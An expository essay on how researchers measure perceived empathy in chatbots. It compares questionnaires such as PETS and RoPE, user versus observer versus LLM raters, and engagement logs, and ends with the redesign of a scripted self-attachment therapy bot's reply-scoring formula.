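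The people in these tests imagined or watched an interaction rather than having one themselves. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) used PETS with a working chatbot based on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Its 234 participants each described two personal problems and got a short piece of advice on each. For some participants, the bot first displayed a "thinking" note for five seconds. Compared with no note, a note about being supportive raised PETS-ER from 35 to 49, and a note about expert knowledge raised PETS-UT from 62 to 72. The total scores for the two kinds of note, 56 and 52, hide this difference, which is a good reason to report both subscales.

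### Trust inside the scale

PETS is awkward for studying whether empathy leads to trust because one of its items, U3, is "I trusted the system". The item was kept because people who felt that a system understood them also tended to trust it. But it fits its subscale less well than the other three items do. Its loading, which measures how strongly an item is related to its subscale, was 0.60, while theirs ranged from 0.81 to 0.94.

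A correlation between PETS and trust is therefore partly built in. Suppose that feeling understood and trusting a bot had nothing to do with each other, and that users differed equally widely on both. PETS-UT is three-quarters understanding and one-quarter trust, so its correlation with the trust answer would still be:

0.25 / √(0.75² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.32

The same calculation gives about 0.11 for the total score, in which trust is one of ten items. A separate trust questionnaire would show less of this overlap, and how much less depends on how closely its answers correlate with U3.

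The remedy is to measure trust separately and relate it to PETS-ER, or to a score without U3, while still reporting the full score for comparison with other studies. For the job-seeker, leaving out U3 lowers PETS-UT from 45 to 35. This user trusted the script, perhaps because its replies weren't odd, but didn't feel that it understood much. Some artificial link between PETS and trust scores remains even without U3, because all ten PETS statements are favourable to the system. People who tend to agree with whatever they read will score high on PETS and probably on a trust questionnaire too.

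How much U3, the trust item, contributes also depends on the language. Schmidmaier, Schöberl and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, produced a German version, had it translated back into English to check the meaning, and compared it with the original using 400 people in total. The two versions had the same two groups of items, comparable loadings and comparable baselines, so German and English speakers with the same impression of a bot should give it about the same score. But U3 had a lower loading in German than in English. Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, tested a Chinese version in the same way. U3's loading was 0.74 in Chinese, against 0.63 in the English comparison group.

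The Chinese results also show that comparing raw scores across countries is risky. Chinese and English-language participants gave the empathic systems similar ratings, but Chinese participants rated the non-empathic ones much higher, by up to 52 points on PETS-ER. This could reflect culture, a reluctance to give extremely low ratings, or the different companies that recruited the two groups. Comparing two bots is safer when the users answer in the same language and are recruited from the same source.

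### Scales for robots and scales from therapy

The Robot's Perceived Empathy scale (RoPE), which Charrier and colleagues published in 2019, is an older alternative. It has one subscale for empathic understanding, with items such as "the robot knows me and my needs", and another for empathic response, with items such as "the robot comforts me when I am upset". *Robotic perceived empathy (RoPE scale)*, an entry in the online HRI Scale Database, lists 16 items, while *Artificial Empathy Classification* (2023) gives 18, perhaps because it counts filler items. The database's reviewers found no factor analysis, reliability figure or validity test for RoPE, which met only five of their 13 criteria.

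RoPE has an advantage over PETS because some of its items are unfavourable, such as "the robot does not understand me", which helps to expose users who agree with everything. But the item describing the robot's response as "fixed and automatic" matters more for comparing scripted and generative bots. Users who notice that they are talking to a script will agree with it, so the bot loses points for being scripted, however kind its lines are. The PETS team had a similar statement, "The system acted rule-based", among its original 100 but dropped it after experts rated the statements for relevance. The two scales could therefore rank a warm script and a bland generative bot in opposite orders.

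Questionnaires from therapy research measure more of the relationship. Barrett-Lennard's Relationship Inventory covers empathic understanding, level of regard (how much the other person seems to value you), unconditionality of regard, and congruence, or genuineness. *Tackling the Scaffolding Paradox* (2026) contains 12 statements on similar themes about a robot that coaches people for interviews. Users answer from −3 to +3 with no 0, so they can't give a neutral answer. Four of the statements are about understanding, for example "The robot usually recognizes what I am feeling." Others are about whether the robot likes the user or shares what is in its "mind". An average of all 12 would give some indication of the relationship, but only a third of it would reflect understanding.

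Unconditional regard is particularly hard to measure in scripted chatbots. A client's report that a therapist's attitude stays the same whatever the client says suggests acceptance, but a user might report the same of a flowchart bot because it ignored what they typed.

The Working Alliance Inventory, also from therapy, includes a bond score for mutual liking, respect and trust between client and helper. *Empathic Grounding* (2024), a study of a robot that talks with people about pain, used the bond items to measure trust and confidence in working with the robot, which is the purpose they suit best. It used other questionnaires to measure the robot's empathy. A bond score such as Woebot's therefore can't replace an empathy rating, and it overlaps with trust more than PETS does.

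Scales with similar names can also measure different things. The State Empathy Scale in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) measures the empathy users feel towards the AI, not the empathy they receive from it.

### When to ask

Users can rate each reply, each conversation or several weeks of use, and *SENSE-7* included all three kinds of rating. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company brought their own tasks and problems to a chatbot, in 695 conversations. Each person used one of four bots without knowing which. The bots ran on models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-4 with instructions to be empathetic, Llama 2, and GPT-3.5 with added notes about the user's intent.

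After each conversation, users went back over the transcript and rated every reply from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), or marked empathy as not relevant. Besides overall empathy, they rated whether the bot:

- recognised their feelings
- understood their perspective
- responded appropriately
- showed concern
- showed interest
- considered their particular circumstances
- remembered and built on earlier exchanges

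The users then rated the conversation as a whole and filled in an exit survey at the end of the study. They considered empathy relevant to only 46% of the replies, so averaging empathy ratings over every message a bot sends can be misleading.

With other factors held constant, conversations with at least one reply rated poor scored 0.66 points lower overall on the five-point scale. The poor reply may have spoiled the conversation. But users rated the replies only after the conversation had ended, so a disappointed user may also have marked individual replies down. Ratings given during the chat would help to separate these explanations, but would interrupt it and make users think about empathy throughout.

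Users' comments show that the bot sometimes lost track of what they had said. One user asked for a short introduction to go in an email and got a five-paragraph email, then complained and got another one. By contrast, a user who had mentioned cutting a dog's walks short felt heard when the bot brought this up later.

In other cases the bot failed to meet an expectation the user had never stated. One user typed "simple steps to adopt" and got advice about adopting a child, but had meant adopting leadership skills. The same user rated replies lower for not including videos, without having asked for any. A reader of the transcript could not have known the user wanted videos, and the study's automatic classifier had only modest success in predicting users' ratings.

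A survey after several weeks can show whether a bot still seems empathetic once users know how it tends to respond, but it reaches only those who stayed. Of the 151 people who had at least one conversation in *SENSE-7*, 42 did not complete the study, and the results exclude them. If people who feel misunderstood are more likely to leave, the survey will make the bot look better than it is. A short rating after the first conversation guards against this because it includes people who never come back.

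Repeated questions can also change what users look for. One *SENSE-7* participant had imagined empathy as remarks like "wow that sounds really hard", but wanted something subtler after having a conversation and reading the study's definitions. Users of both bots should therefore get the same questions at the same points.

### Engagement

Engagement, meaning how involved users are, needs its own measure. People may return every day to a bot they find useful but cold, or feel understood once and have no reason to return. The simplest way to measure engagement is again to ask users. Participants in *A Robot That Listens* (2025) completed PETS and also answered questions about, for example, how much they enjoyed talking to the robot and how interesting the conversation was. The same questionnaire includes a question about how much the robot seemed to pay attention. This is close to empathy, so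 it is better to report that answer separately from enjoyment.

In *SENSE-7*, overall empathy ratings correlated at 0.63 with feeling engaged in the conversation and at 0.60 with wanting to use the bot again for the same task. Since the same people answered all these questions in one sitting, a good mood or a successful task could have raised every answer. The experiment by Cox and colleagues is a stricter test because it randomly assigned people to see different notes. The supportive note clearly raised the PETS score, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much they wanted to talk to the bot again, with averages of 4.4 out of 7 with the note and 3.8 without it.

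Software logs avoid the problems of memory and politeness. They typically provide the number of sessions (separate periods of use), active days (days with at least one session) and messages, but not the reasons for users' behavior. Users may send many messages because they are confiding in a bot or because they are correcting it. In *SENSE-7*, one user needed four rounds of feedback to get a detailed plan for a backpacking trip. Conversations that included a poor reply were longer, at 11.7 turns on average compared with 9.5, and users wrote longer messages in them. Longer conversations also have more replies that could go wrong, so these figures don't prove that poor replies prolong a conversation. But they do show that a high message count is not enough to establish that users are satisfied.

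Message counts are even less useful for comparing a script with a generative bot. A flowchart determines how many exchanges an exercise takes, so everyone who finishes a ten-step exercise sends about ten messages. A generative bot that ends each reply with a question may keep people typing longer. Counts of sessions and active days depend less on these design choices, but reminders and payments affect them. *SENSE-7* participants got a daily reminder and $10 for each conversation after the fifth, up to a limit, so the number of conversations is a poor measure of how much they wanted to talk. Users of a mental health app may also stop because they feel better.

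Reading a sample of the longest conversations helps explain why they ran long. If users keep rephrasing the same request, the chatbot has failed to understand them, whereas new details about their lives suggest interest. Briefly asking users whether they enjoyed the conversation or found it helpful can then show whether they saw it the same way.

### Comparing two bots: a worked example

Suppose ten people each talk to a scripted bot and a generative bot, in random order, about the same kind of problem, and fill in PETS after each conversation. User 1 is the job-seeker, whose ten answers gave the scripted bot a score of 48. All the scores are invented.

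| User | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 48 | 22 | 73 | 31 | 58 | 15 | 80 | 44 | 54 | 35 | 46 |
| Generative | 62 | 44 | 67 | 61 | 63 | 27 | 70 | 69 | 57 | 50 | 57 |
| Difference | 14 | 22 | −6 | 30 | 5 | 12 | −10 | 25 | 3 | 15 | 11 |

The generative bot scores 11 points higher on average, though two users prefer the script. The ten differences have a standard deviation of 13.1. Dividing this by the square root of the number of users gives the standard error, which measures how uncertain the mean difference is:

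standard error = 13.1 / √10 ≈ 4.1

For ten users, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors on each side (the multiplier comes from a statistical table and approaches 1.96 in large samples):

11 ± 2.26 × 4.1 ≈ 1.7 to 20.3

The interval excludes zero, so the data favour the generative bot. But with only ten users, the true difference could be anything from negligible to very large.

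If the same 20 scores had come from 20 different people, ten for each bot, the interval would run from about −6 to 28 and include zero. Some people rate everything higher than others do, and comparing each user's scores for the two bots removes much of that variation. However, users who try both bots can see what the study is comparing and may exaggerate the contrast. When each user tries only one bot, the study needs many more people. PETS scores in Cox and colleagues' experiment had a standard deviation of about 25 within each group. With that much variation, a study needs about 190 users per bot to estimate the difference to within 5 points.

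The calculation should be repeated for PETS-ER, PETS-UT and a total without the trust item. If the generative bot leads only on PETS-UT, users may have found it better at understanding what they wanted but no warmer.

### Which instrument to use

| Purpose | Instrument | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check in a working app | One item, such as "The chatbot understood how I felt" | Gives no reason for a low rating |
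| Comparing two bots | PETS after a real conversation, with both subscales reported | All items are favourable to the system |
| Testing whether empathy is linked to trust | PETS-ER, or PETS without U3, plus a separate trust questionnaire | General liking can still raise both scores |
| Comparison with earlier robot studies | RoPE | Little testing; penalises replies that seem automatic |
| Quality of the relationship over weeks | Relationship Inventory or Working Alliance bond score | Covers much more than empathy |
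| Finding the replies that fail | Ratings of each reply, with comments | Slow, and makes users think about empathy |
| Continued use | Logged sessions and active days, plus a question about enjoyment | Reminders and payments raise the counts |

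## Choosing who judges: users, outside readers or software

A researcher can have empathy judged by the person who had the conversation, by people who only read it, or by a program that scores the text. The choice can reverse the result. Outside readers who compare written replies usually rate language models above people, but in *The Illusion of Empathy: How AI Chatbots Shape Conversation Perception* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2025), people who had just taken part in a conversation rated bots well below human partners.

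### Readers who compare written replies

In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared replies to 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. The replies came from hired writers with a background in psychology and from three language models from 2023 and 2024. Other people rated how empathic each reply was. The human replies averaged 3.71, compared with 4.14 for Llama 3.1, 4.18 for GPT-4 Turbo and 4.20 for Qwen2.5. The standardised differences, 0.37 to 0.45, are between small and medium.

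Length can't explain this result, though readers may take a long message as a sign of effort. The human replies averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's and more than those of the other two models.

Other studies agree. *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses* pools recent comparisons of this kind. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, all 19 of its effect sizes favoured AI, with a pooled Hedges' g of 0.54 (Cohen's d corrected for small samples). If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen AI reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time. The accompanying review by Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), adds that people still prefer to receive empathy from a human, even when they rate the AI's words higher.

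In medicine, 13 of the 15 studies in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026) favoured AI. A strength of nearly all of them is that raters did not know who had written each reply. But most used a single question to measure empathy, and the raters included medical students and people standing in for patients. In one study, patients heard the replies as audio, but the people who rated empathy saw only a transcript. These results show that a model's text reads as more empathic to someone who did not need the help. They do not show whether the same is true of what Barrett-Lennard called received empathy, the speaker's own awareness of being understood.

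The choice of readers also matters. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings from crowd workers and trained experts, who applied the same definitions to the same conversations. The median agreement was a weighted kappa of 0.33 (this version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses), and the crowd gave higher scores than the experts. Comparisons between bots would still be valid if the crowd inflated every reply's score equally, but not if untrained readers reward surface signs of warmth that one bot produces more often than another.

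### People who took part in the conversation

Liu and colleagues analysed 155 text conversations, 96 between a person and a bot and 59 between two people. The participants, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read a news article, discussed it with a partner and rated that partner. The bots ran on GPT-3.5 in 2023 and GPT-4 in 2024, with instructions to act like a highly empathetic person and write no more than two sentences at a time.

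Human partners averaged 5.42 for empathy on a scale from 1 to 7, and bots averaged 4.04. Bots also scored lower on every component of empathy. The gap was 0.75 points on a scale from 0 to 4 for sharing the user's emotions, and 0.33 points on the same scale for seeing the user's point of view. Users felt equally close to humans and bots.

Yet the bots did better on the quality of the conversation, which only the 2024 participants rated. The statistical models behind this finding also took empathy ratings into account, and the bots' advantage was largest where those ratings were low. Conversations with humans who seemed unempathetic were usually poor, but the link between empathy and quality was about half as strong for bots, so a bot could seem unempathetic and still be good to talk to. Someone who measures only satisfaction could therefore miss an empathy problem, or find that users of that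 particular bot don't mind it.

The two studies differ in much more than who did the rating:

| | Gueorguieva and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Someone outside the exchange | The person who had just had the conversation |
| Material | One written reply to a post | A whole conversation |
| Subject | The post writer's own trouble | A news article |
| AI messages | 147 to 234 words on average | One or two sentences each |
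| Human side | Hired writers with a psychology background | Other online workers |
| Empathy, human and AI | 3.71 and 4.14 to 4.20 | 5.42 and 4.04 |

The skill of the people the models were compared with can't explain the reversal, because the models beat the writers with psychological training and lost to the ordinary online workers. Other differences could explain it.

Users in the study by Liu and colleagues knew, or could know, what they were talking to, which may have lowered their ratings of the bots. The label "Bot:" appeared before the bot's messages, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group of users who were unaware of it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-written replies seemed more empathic when labelled as human, although *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* found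 no such penalty for the AI label. The wording of the question also put the bots at a disadvantage. Users had to judge whether their partner had "genuine empathy", and a user who believes that machines feel nothing might answer no however good the conversation was.

But the label probably isn't the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, rate the same conversations without being told which partner was a bot. It gave human partners an average of 4.98 and bots 4.10, so the text itself must have contained some of the difference. (GPT-4o could identify bots and people with 61% accuracy, so it may have partly recognised the bots' style and marked them down for it.)

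The form of the exchange is a more likely source. Programs trained on EPITOME, the coding scheme for emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations, scored the bots higher than people on warmth (0.52 against 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 2) but much lower on understanding of the other person's experience (0.07 against 0.31). A bot limited to two sentences can say "That's so sad" but has little room to work out why the user finds it sad. A single reply of 150 words has room for both. Single replies also hide repetition. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that most model replies follow one template, which a reader sees once per post but a user could see at every turn.

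Unlike an outside reader, a participant also knows whether a guess such as "you really wanted this" is true. This should be the main advantage of asking users, but Liu and colleagues' design made little use of it because the users were discussing other people's misfortunes. One question asked whether the partner could identify with the situation in the article, so a low score on it doesn't necessarily mean that the user felt misunderstood.

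We therefore can't tell from this comparison which difference reversed the result. To find out, researchers could have users discuss their own problems with a person or a bot, then show the same conversations to outside readers. They would hide the partner's identity from half the users and half the readers. Without such a test, we can't conclude from readers' preference for AI text that users feel better understood by a bot, or from the ratings of these two bots that users generally feel less understood.

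### Observers who code a conversation

Some researchers prefer outside observers on principle. In *Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems*, Concannon and Tomalin (2023) distinguish ratings by the system itself (first-person), by the user (second-person) and by an observer (third-person). They dismiss first-person ratings for machines. When they asked BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from 2022, whether it was empathetic, it replied "of course", which reflects only its training data.

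Users' ratings of a chatbot's empathy are useful, but because a generative bot's replies vary, only one user ever has a given conversation and can rate it as a participant. Any number of observers can read the transcript, and their ratings can be averaged and checked for agreement.

Concannon and Tomalin therefore adapted a scale for observers of psychotherapy into the Empathy Scale for Human-Computer Communication (ESHCC). An observer reads the whole conversation and rates the bot from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extensively) on ten items:

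- concern for the user
- expressiveness, or varying its language to suit the user's mood
- acknowledging the user's feelings or matching their intensity
- warmth
- attunement to the user's inner world, beyond the surface of the words
- understanding how the user thinks
- understanding what the user feels
- accepting those feelings without judgement
- responsiveness, or following the user's lead
- avoiding credibility fallacies

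A credibility fallacy is a statement in which the bot claims an experience it can't have had. "It often helps me when I can't sleep", said of chamomile tea, is an example, while "Some people say chamomile tea helps" is fine because it makes no such claim.

Two of these items affect the scores of scripted and generative bots very differently. A flowchart bot steers the conversation by design, so it will score low on responsiveness even if users like the structure. A writer can easily keep false claims of experience out of a script, but a generative model may produce them unprompted. These opposite effects can cancel out in the total, so a comparison should report the items separately.

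The argument for observers is also weaker than it looks. Twenty readers of one transcript can establish how that transcript reads, but the bot's next conversation may be much better or worse. Twenty users each rate a different conversation, so their average reflects variation between conversations as well as between raters. Observers can match that only if they read many transcripts. Concannon and Tomalin had not yet validated the scale when they published it, and they don't assume that users want a bot that scores 7 on every item.

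Xu and Jiang (2024), in *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialogue Responses*, separate what a speaker expresses from what the listener perceives. After exclusions, they had 1,833 customer-service chats between people. For one message in each chat, raters marked which of 16 intentions it expressed, such as apologising, explaining or showing sympathy. The raters also scored four aspects of perceived empathy from 1 to 5: engagement, understanding, sympathy and helpfulness.

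Messages that expressed sympathy scored higher for perceived sympathy (3.48, against 3.04 without it) but no higher for helpfulness. Messages that explained something scored no higher for perceived sympathy, but satisfaction with the whole chat averaged 4.00 when the sampled message contained an explanation and 3.73 when it did not. Of the four aspects, helpfulness correlated most strongly with satisfaction (0.58), while sympathy barely correlated with it (0.10). Customers with a billing problem presumably want the bill corrected, so these figures may not apply to people in distress.

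The "perceived" ratings call for caution, however, because outside raters made them, not the customers. The raters judged satisfaction by imagining themselves in the customer's place. Xu and Jiang acknowledge that such raters may judge imperfectly, but note that customers' own feedback can be biased too. Their results show how two kinds of judgement by an observer relate to each other, but not whether either matches what the customer felt. Readers of any study that reports "perceived empathy" should check whose perception was measured.

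### Software as a rater

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use programs instead, either training a classifier on examples that people have coded or giving a language model the definitions and prompting it for a score. Xu and Jiang tried both methods on the forum replies coded with EPITOME. A 2023 version of GPT-4 matched the human codes 65% of the time, or 61% when given examples. A much smaller model trained on coded replies reached 89%.

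Language models have improved since then. The comparison by Kumar and colleagues included Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, and found that crowd workers gave higher scores than both the experts and the language models. A recent model may now be a better choice than untrained readers for scoring expressed empathy by a published definition.

Predicting what a user felt is harder. *SENSE-7*, a Microsoft study in which employees rated their own conversations with a chatbot, is a good test because it allows predictions to be compared with users' own ratings. GPT-4o rated 672 complete conversations, using definitions of the seven dimensions of empathy and a guide to the five-point scale. The rank correlation between its scores and the users' was 0.369, where 1 would mean that both ranked the conversations in the same order and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. After rounding, its score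 matched the user's 48.7% of the time.

GPT-4o's 48.7% accuracy is well above the 20% expected from random guessing among five answers, but only slightly above what a program would score by always answering "very good". Users' ratings averaged out to "very good" in 314 of the 672 conversations (46.7%), so GPT-4o was right in only about 13 more. The rank correlation is better evidence that it detected something, though it corresponds to only about 14% of the variation in users' rankings. Only 20 conversations came out as poor or very poor, too few to establish whether GPT-4o could find the failures that a designer most needs to know about.

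The GPT-4o ratings collected by Liu and colleagues also show that software can match users' average ratings and still be a poor replacement for users. GPT-4o rated bots lower than people on average, reproducing the gap in users' ratings, but its scores for individual bots had a correlation of just 0.06 with users' scores. Its ratings therefore gave almost no indication of which bot conversations users had found empathetic.

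A better model would probably narrow these gaps, but some of the information isn't in the transcript, such as one *SENSE-7* user's unstated wish for videos.

### An activity coach whose users hardly noticed

*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, June 2026) used both kinds of measure on the same bots and got different results. The researchers built three versions of a WhatsApp coach that encouraged inactive people to exercise. All three ran on GPT-4o and began with a session about the user's habits and obstacles. They then checked in every 48 hours with three set questions and, for users under stress, a short relaxation exercise.

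The low-empathy version had instructions not to respond empathetically. The standard version had instructions to be empathetic but no detailed guidance in the check-ins. The high-empathy version had an extra component that detected openings for empathy, such as "I could have done better". The component selected each response strategy about as often as health professionals do in the same situation, then instructed GPT-4o to use the selected strategy.

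Participants switched versions every week for six weeks, in one of three orders, so that each person used every version twice. Of the 33 who started, 16 left before trying all three versions. After further exclusions, the analysis covered 13 people, ten of them women and nearly all aged 30 or under.

Participants' weekly ratings of the bot's empathy averaged 4.62 for the low-empathy version, 4.79 for the standard one and 4.96 for the high-empathy one. This was the intended order, but the differences were not statistically significant, and some participants rated the low-empathy version as the most empathetic. In exit interviews with nine participants, many said they had not noticed any change from week to week. One "did not really care about it being empathetic", because the bot's job was to get people moving. Others did notice, and one felt that the high-empathy version "was actually listening".

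Li and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro score 237 conversations, including those of people who later dropped out, on EPITOME's three behaviours. The low-empathy version scored significantly lower on all three. The other two versions did not differ significantly from each other, so the elaborate component added little that Gemini could detect over GPT-4o alone.

Expressed empathy was also associated with some benefits. When the bot showed more warmth in a conversation, users were afterwards more likely to find the advice useful (a correlation of 0.25), to intend to follow it (0.16) and to feel confident that they could (0.14). Intention and confidence also rose faster with the high-empathy version than with the low-empathy one, by 0.011 points a day on a five-point scale, or nearly half a point over six weeks. Of the 18 people who did not finish, half had their last conversation with the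 low-empathy version and a sixth with the high-empathy one.

Li and colleagues conclude that empathy can influence people who don't consciously notice it, much as a friendly tone can make advice more persuasive, so lay users' ratings may understate its effect. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The largest correlation accounts for about 6% of the variation in rankings, and it may arise partly because keen users give the bot more to respond warmly to. The low-empathy version had slightly higher average ratings for usefulness and intention, and average step counts did not differ significantly. The 18 dropouts split nine, six and three across the three versions, but a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five even if people were equally likely to leave each version.

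The study was also too small to show that users can't perceive empathy. With 13 people, each weekly average had a margin of error of about 0.8 points, more than twice the largest difference between versions, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. People also may not look for empathy in a fitness bot if they don't expect it. Of the 106 people who answered the recruitment survey, more wanted a direct coach than an empathetic one.

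The users who gave the low-empathy version top marks were reporting their own experience. If they felt cared for by a blunt bot, they weren't making a mistake, as a coder does who overlooks an expression of concern in the text. Gemini's scores confirm that the three versions differed as planned, or at least that one differed from the other two, but they can't be used to overrule the participants on whether the difference came across.

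### Matching the rater to the question

No other rater has yet predicted users' answers well enough to replace them, so researchers still need to ask users whether they feel understood.

Outside readers are more useful before a bot is released. If a team has three drafts of a scripted line for people who report sadness, a hundred readers can compare them in an afternoon, and the result will apply to every user who later sees that line. Testing a generative bot this way takes a large sample of its replies. In either case, readers should not know which bot or person wrote the text they are rating.

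Trained coders can establish what the text contains, and software can extend their work to thousands of conversations and track whether a new version of a bot expresses less concern than the last. The software's scores don't reliably show which individual users felt misunderstood. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that models favour text they generated themselves, so it is safer to score conversations with a model from a different family than the bot's.

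When an experiment changes a bot's wording to see how it affects users, it is worth having both users and a coder or program rate the conversations. Without a coder or program to check the text, a result of "no difference" could mean that users were indifferent to the change or that the change never appeared in the bot's replies. Both kinds of rater should judge the same conversations, so that any disagreement comes from the raters and not from the material.

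Disagreements between users and coders can then guide the next step. If coders find plenty of sympathy in a script but users rate it low for understanding, as the job-seeker did with the flowchart bot in the previous section, adding more sympathy is unlikely to help. The designers should instead look for messages that the bot ignored or misread, and ask users whether they discount kindness from a machine. If coders find little empathy but users are content, as some were with the blunt activity coach, the bot may not need to change.

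A team that wants to rely on software should first test it against its own users. It could collect a few hundred conversations with users' ratings, have the program score them, and check whether the program is more accurate than always guessing the most common rating. The team should also calculate the correlation between the program's scores and users' ratings separately for each bot, because a program that merely scores one bot higher than another can look accurate when the data are pooled. The sample also has to be reasonably large. With 100 conversations, a correlation of 0.37 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.19 to 0.53, which is too wide to distinguish a nearly useless rater from a fairly good one.

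## A scripted therapy coach few users found empathetic, and its rebuilding

In 2021, researchers at Imperial College London asked users of the scripted self-attachment therapy chatbot mentioned in earlier sections whether it had displayed empathy, and only 20% agreed. The researchers kept the bot's flowchart, reworded its messages, and put the same question to a new group, most of whom agreed. The redesign is documented in detail, including the scoring formula, but the two surveys are weak evidence of how well it worked.

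Self-attachment technique is a psychotherapy that people practise on their own. Abbas Edalat, a computer scientist at Imperial, based it on attachment theory, which links some adult emotional disorders to insecure bonds with caregivers in childhood. The user takes two roles, an adult self and a childhood self, and often uses an old photograph to picture the child. The adult self then comforts and raises the child as a good parent would. The technique had 20 exercises, called protocols, and the chatbot's main function was to recommend suitable ones.

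Ali Ghachem built the first coach entirely from rules. *A deep-learning assisted empathetic guide for self-attachment therapy* (Alazraki, 2021) describes how it recognised emotions. Each emotion had a list of words that counted for it and another of words that counted against it, and the coach chose the emotion with the highest score. If emotions tied, it chose whichever came first in a fixed order, which began with happiness. A message with no listed words scored zero for every emotion, so the coach treated its writer as happy. If the lists lacked "crying" and "blew", it would have made this mistake with the job-seeker who wrote, "I've been crying since the interview. I blew it."

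Half the users disagreed that this bot displayed empathy. Only 30% found the conversation engaging, and 40% found the platform useful.

### The same flowchart with a better emotion detector

Alazraki and colleagues focused on Barrett-Lennard's expressive phase. They wanted warmer and more varied messages, but they did not trust the generative models of 2021 to write to people in distress.

The conversation still followed a fixed flowchart. The user chose one of five personas and answered the question "How are you feeling?" in their own words. A learned classifier labelled the answer as sadness, anger, anxiety/fear or happiness. The bot then asked the user to confirm this label, and the user could correct it by choosing from a list.

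If the emotion was negative, the bot asked about its cause and then asked further questions drawn at random from a fixed set. One was whether users always blame themselves when something goes wrong. If the job-seeker said yes, the bot added four protocols to its recommendations and presented the list. If the job-seeker said no, it added a different protocol and asked another question. After trying an exercise, the user could report only "I feel better" or "I feel worse".

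The team built the classifier by training RoBERTa, an existing language model suited to classifying text, first on labelled Twitter messages and then on descriptions of feelings from paid online workers. The team set aside about a tenth of the 1,181 descriptions for testing. The classifier labelled 95% of the test descriptions correctly, compared with 63% for the old keyword method.

However, the online workers had written as if they felt a given emotion, and real users may express themselves less clearly. In the later survey, 63% of users agreed that the bot was good at guessing their emotion. Some said four categories were too few and too extreme, since the bot treated someone who was "slightly worried" as anxious or scared. Test accuracy can't reveal this problem because the test used only the same four categories.

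### Recombining sentences that people wrote

The team asked the online workers to rewrite the flowchart's 45 basic messages with more empathy for someone feeling a particular emotion, and collected 2,143 versions of one to three sentences each. One worker began with "That's tough", then asked whether the event was recent, and ended by saying that the person's feelings were valid either way.

The team cut the versions into sentences and sorted these by position:

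- **Opening:** usually an expression of sympathy.
- **Middle:** the sentence most likely to carry the main question or message.
- **Closing:** often reassurance.

If a version had one sentence, the program put it in the middle list. If a version had two sentences and the first was a question, they went into the middle and closing lists, in that order. Otherwise, they went into the opening and middle lists.

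The program then joined every opening to every middle and every closing among versions of the same basic message, and it could leave out the opening or closing. For example, four openings, ten middles and five closings give (4 + 1) × 10 × (5 + 1) = 300 messages. In total, 2,143 versions became 94,993. Another reason to combine sentences was that human raters had found messages of two or three sentences more empathetic, on average, than single sentences.

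This is a fairly safe way to vary a script because a person has written and checked every sentence, but nobody has checked every combination. A closing that begins "Either way" makes sense after "Was that recent or a while ago?" but not after "What happened?" Alazraki and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations were repetitive or contradictory.

Recombination limits what a bot can say but doesn't improve its understanding of the user, so a harmless sentence can still be a poor reply. This bot could not recognise mentions of self-harm, and the team warned that its replies to them might be inappropriate.

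### How the program chose a reply

Many of the combinations were clumsy or cold, so the program had to choose among them. At each step it drew 15 suitable messages at random and sent the one with the highest score on this formula, where u is the candidate message:

R(u) = 1 × empathy + 0.75 × fluency + 2 × novelty

Each of the three terms runs from 0 to 1.

The **empathy** term comes from another trained language model. Three people, two of them volunteers who had worked in healthcare, labelled 1,100 of the rewritten messages as 0 (not empathetic), 1 or 2 (strongly empathetic). The model learned to predict the majority label, so the term reflects outside readers' judgement rather than the user's. The program divides the prediction by 2. The three raters rarely all agreed, and the model matched their combined label about 80% of the time.

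**Fluency** depends on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The program takes 1 divided by the perplexity, subtracts 0.01 for each repeated word (ignoring common words such as "the"), and divides by 0.16, the highest value in the collection. A message with a perplexity of 15.6 and no repeated words scores (1 / 15.6) / 0.16 ≈ 0.4. Negative results count as 0.

**Novelty** measures how much a candidate differs from the bot's earlier messages, of which the program keeps up to 50. To compare two messages, it looks at single words, then pairs of neighbouring words, then groups of three, and so on up to the length of the shorter message, N words:

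distance = [(1 − s₁)¹ + (1 − s₂)² + … + (1 − s_N)^N] / N

Here s₁ is the share of the shorter message's words that also occur in the other message, s₂ is the share of its word pairs that do, and so on. The distance is 1 if the messages have no words in common and 0 if one contains the whole of the other. A message's novelty is its average distance from all the saved messages.

Suppose the bot has sent only "How are you feeling?" and "I'm so sorry you feel this way." It now has to ask whether something happened recently, choosing from three candidates instead of 15 for simplicity. The messages and their empathy and fluency scores are invented, but the novelty scores follow from the formula.

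| Candidate | Empathy | Fluency | Novelty | R(u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Did this happen recently?" | 0 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0 + 0.45 + 1.94 = 2.39 |
| B. "I'm so sorry you feel this way. Did this happen recently?" | 1 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 1 + 0.60 + 0.94 = 2.54 |
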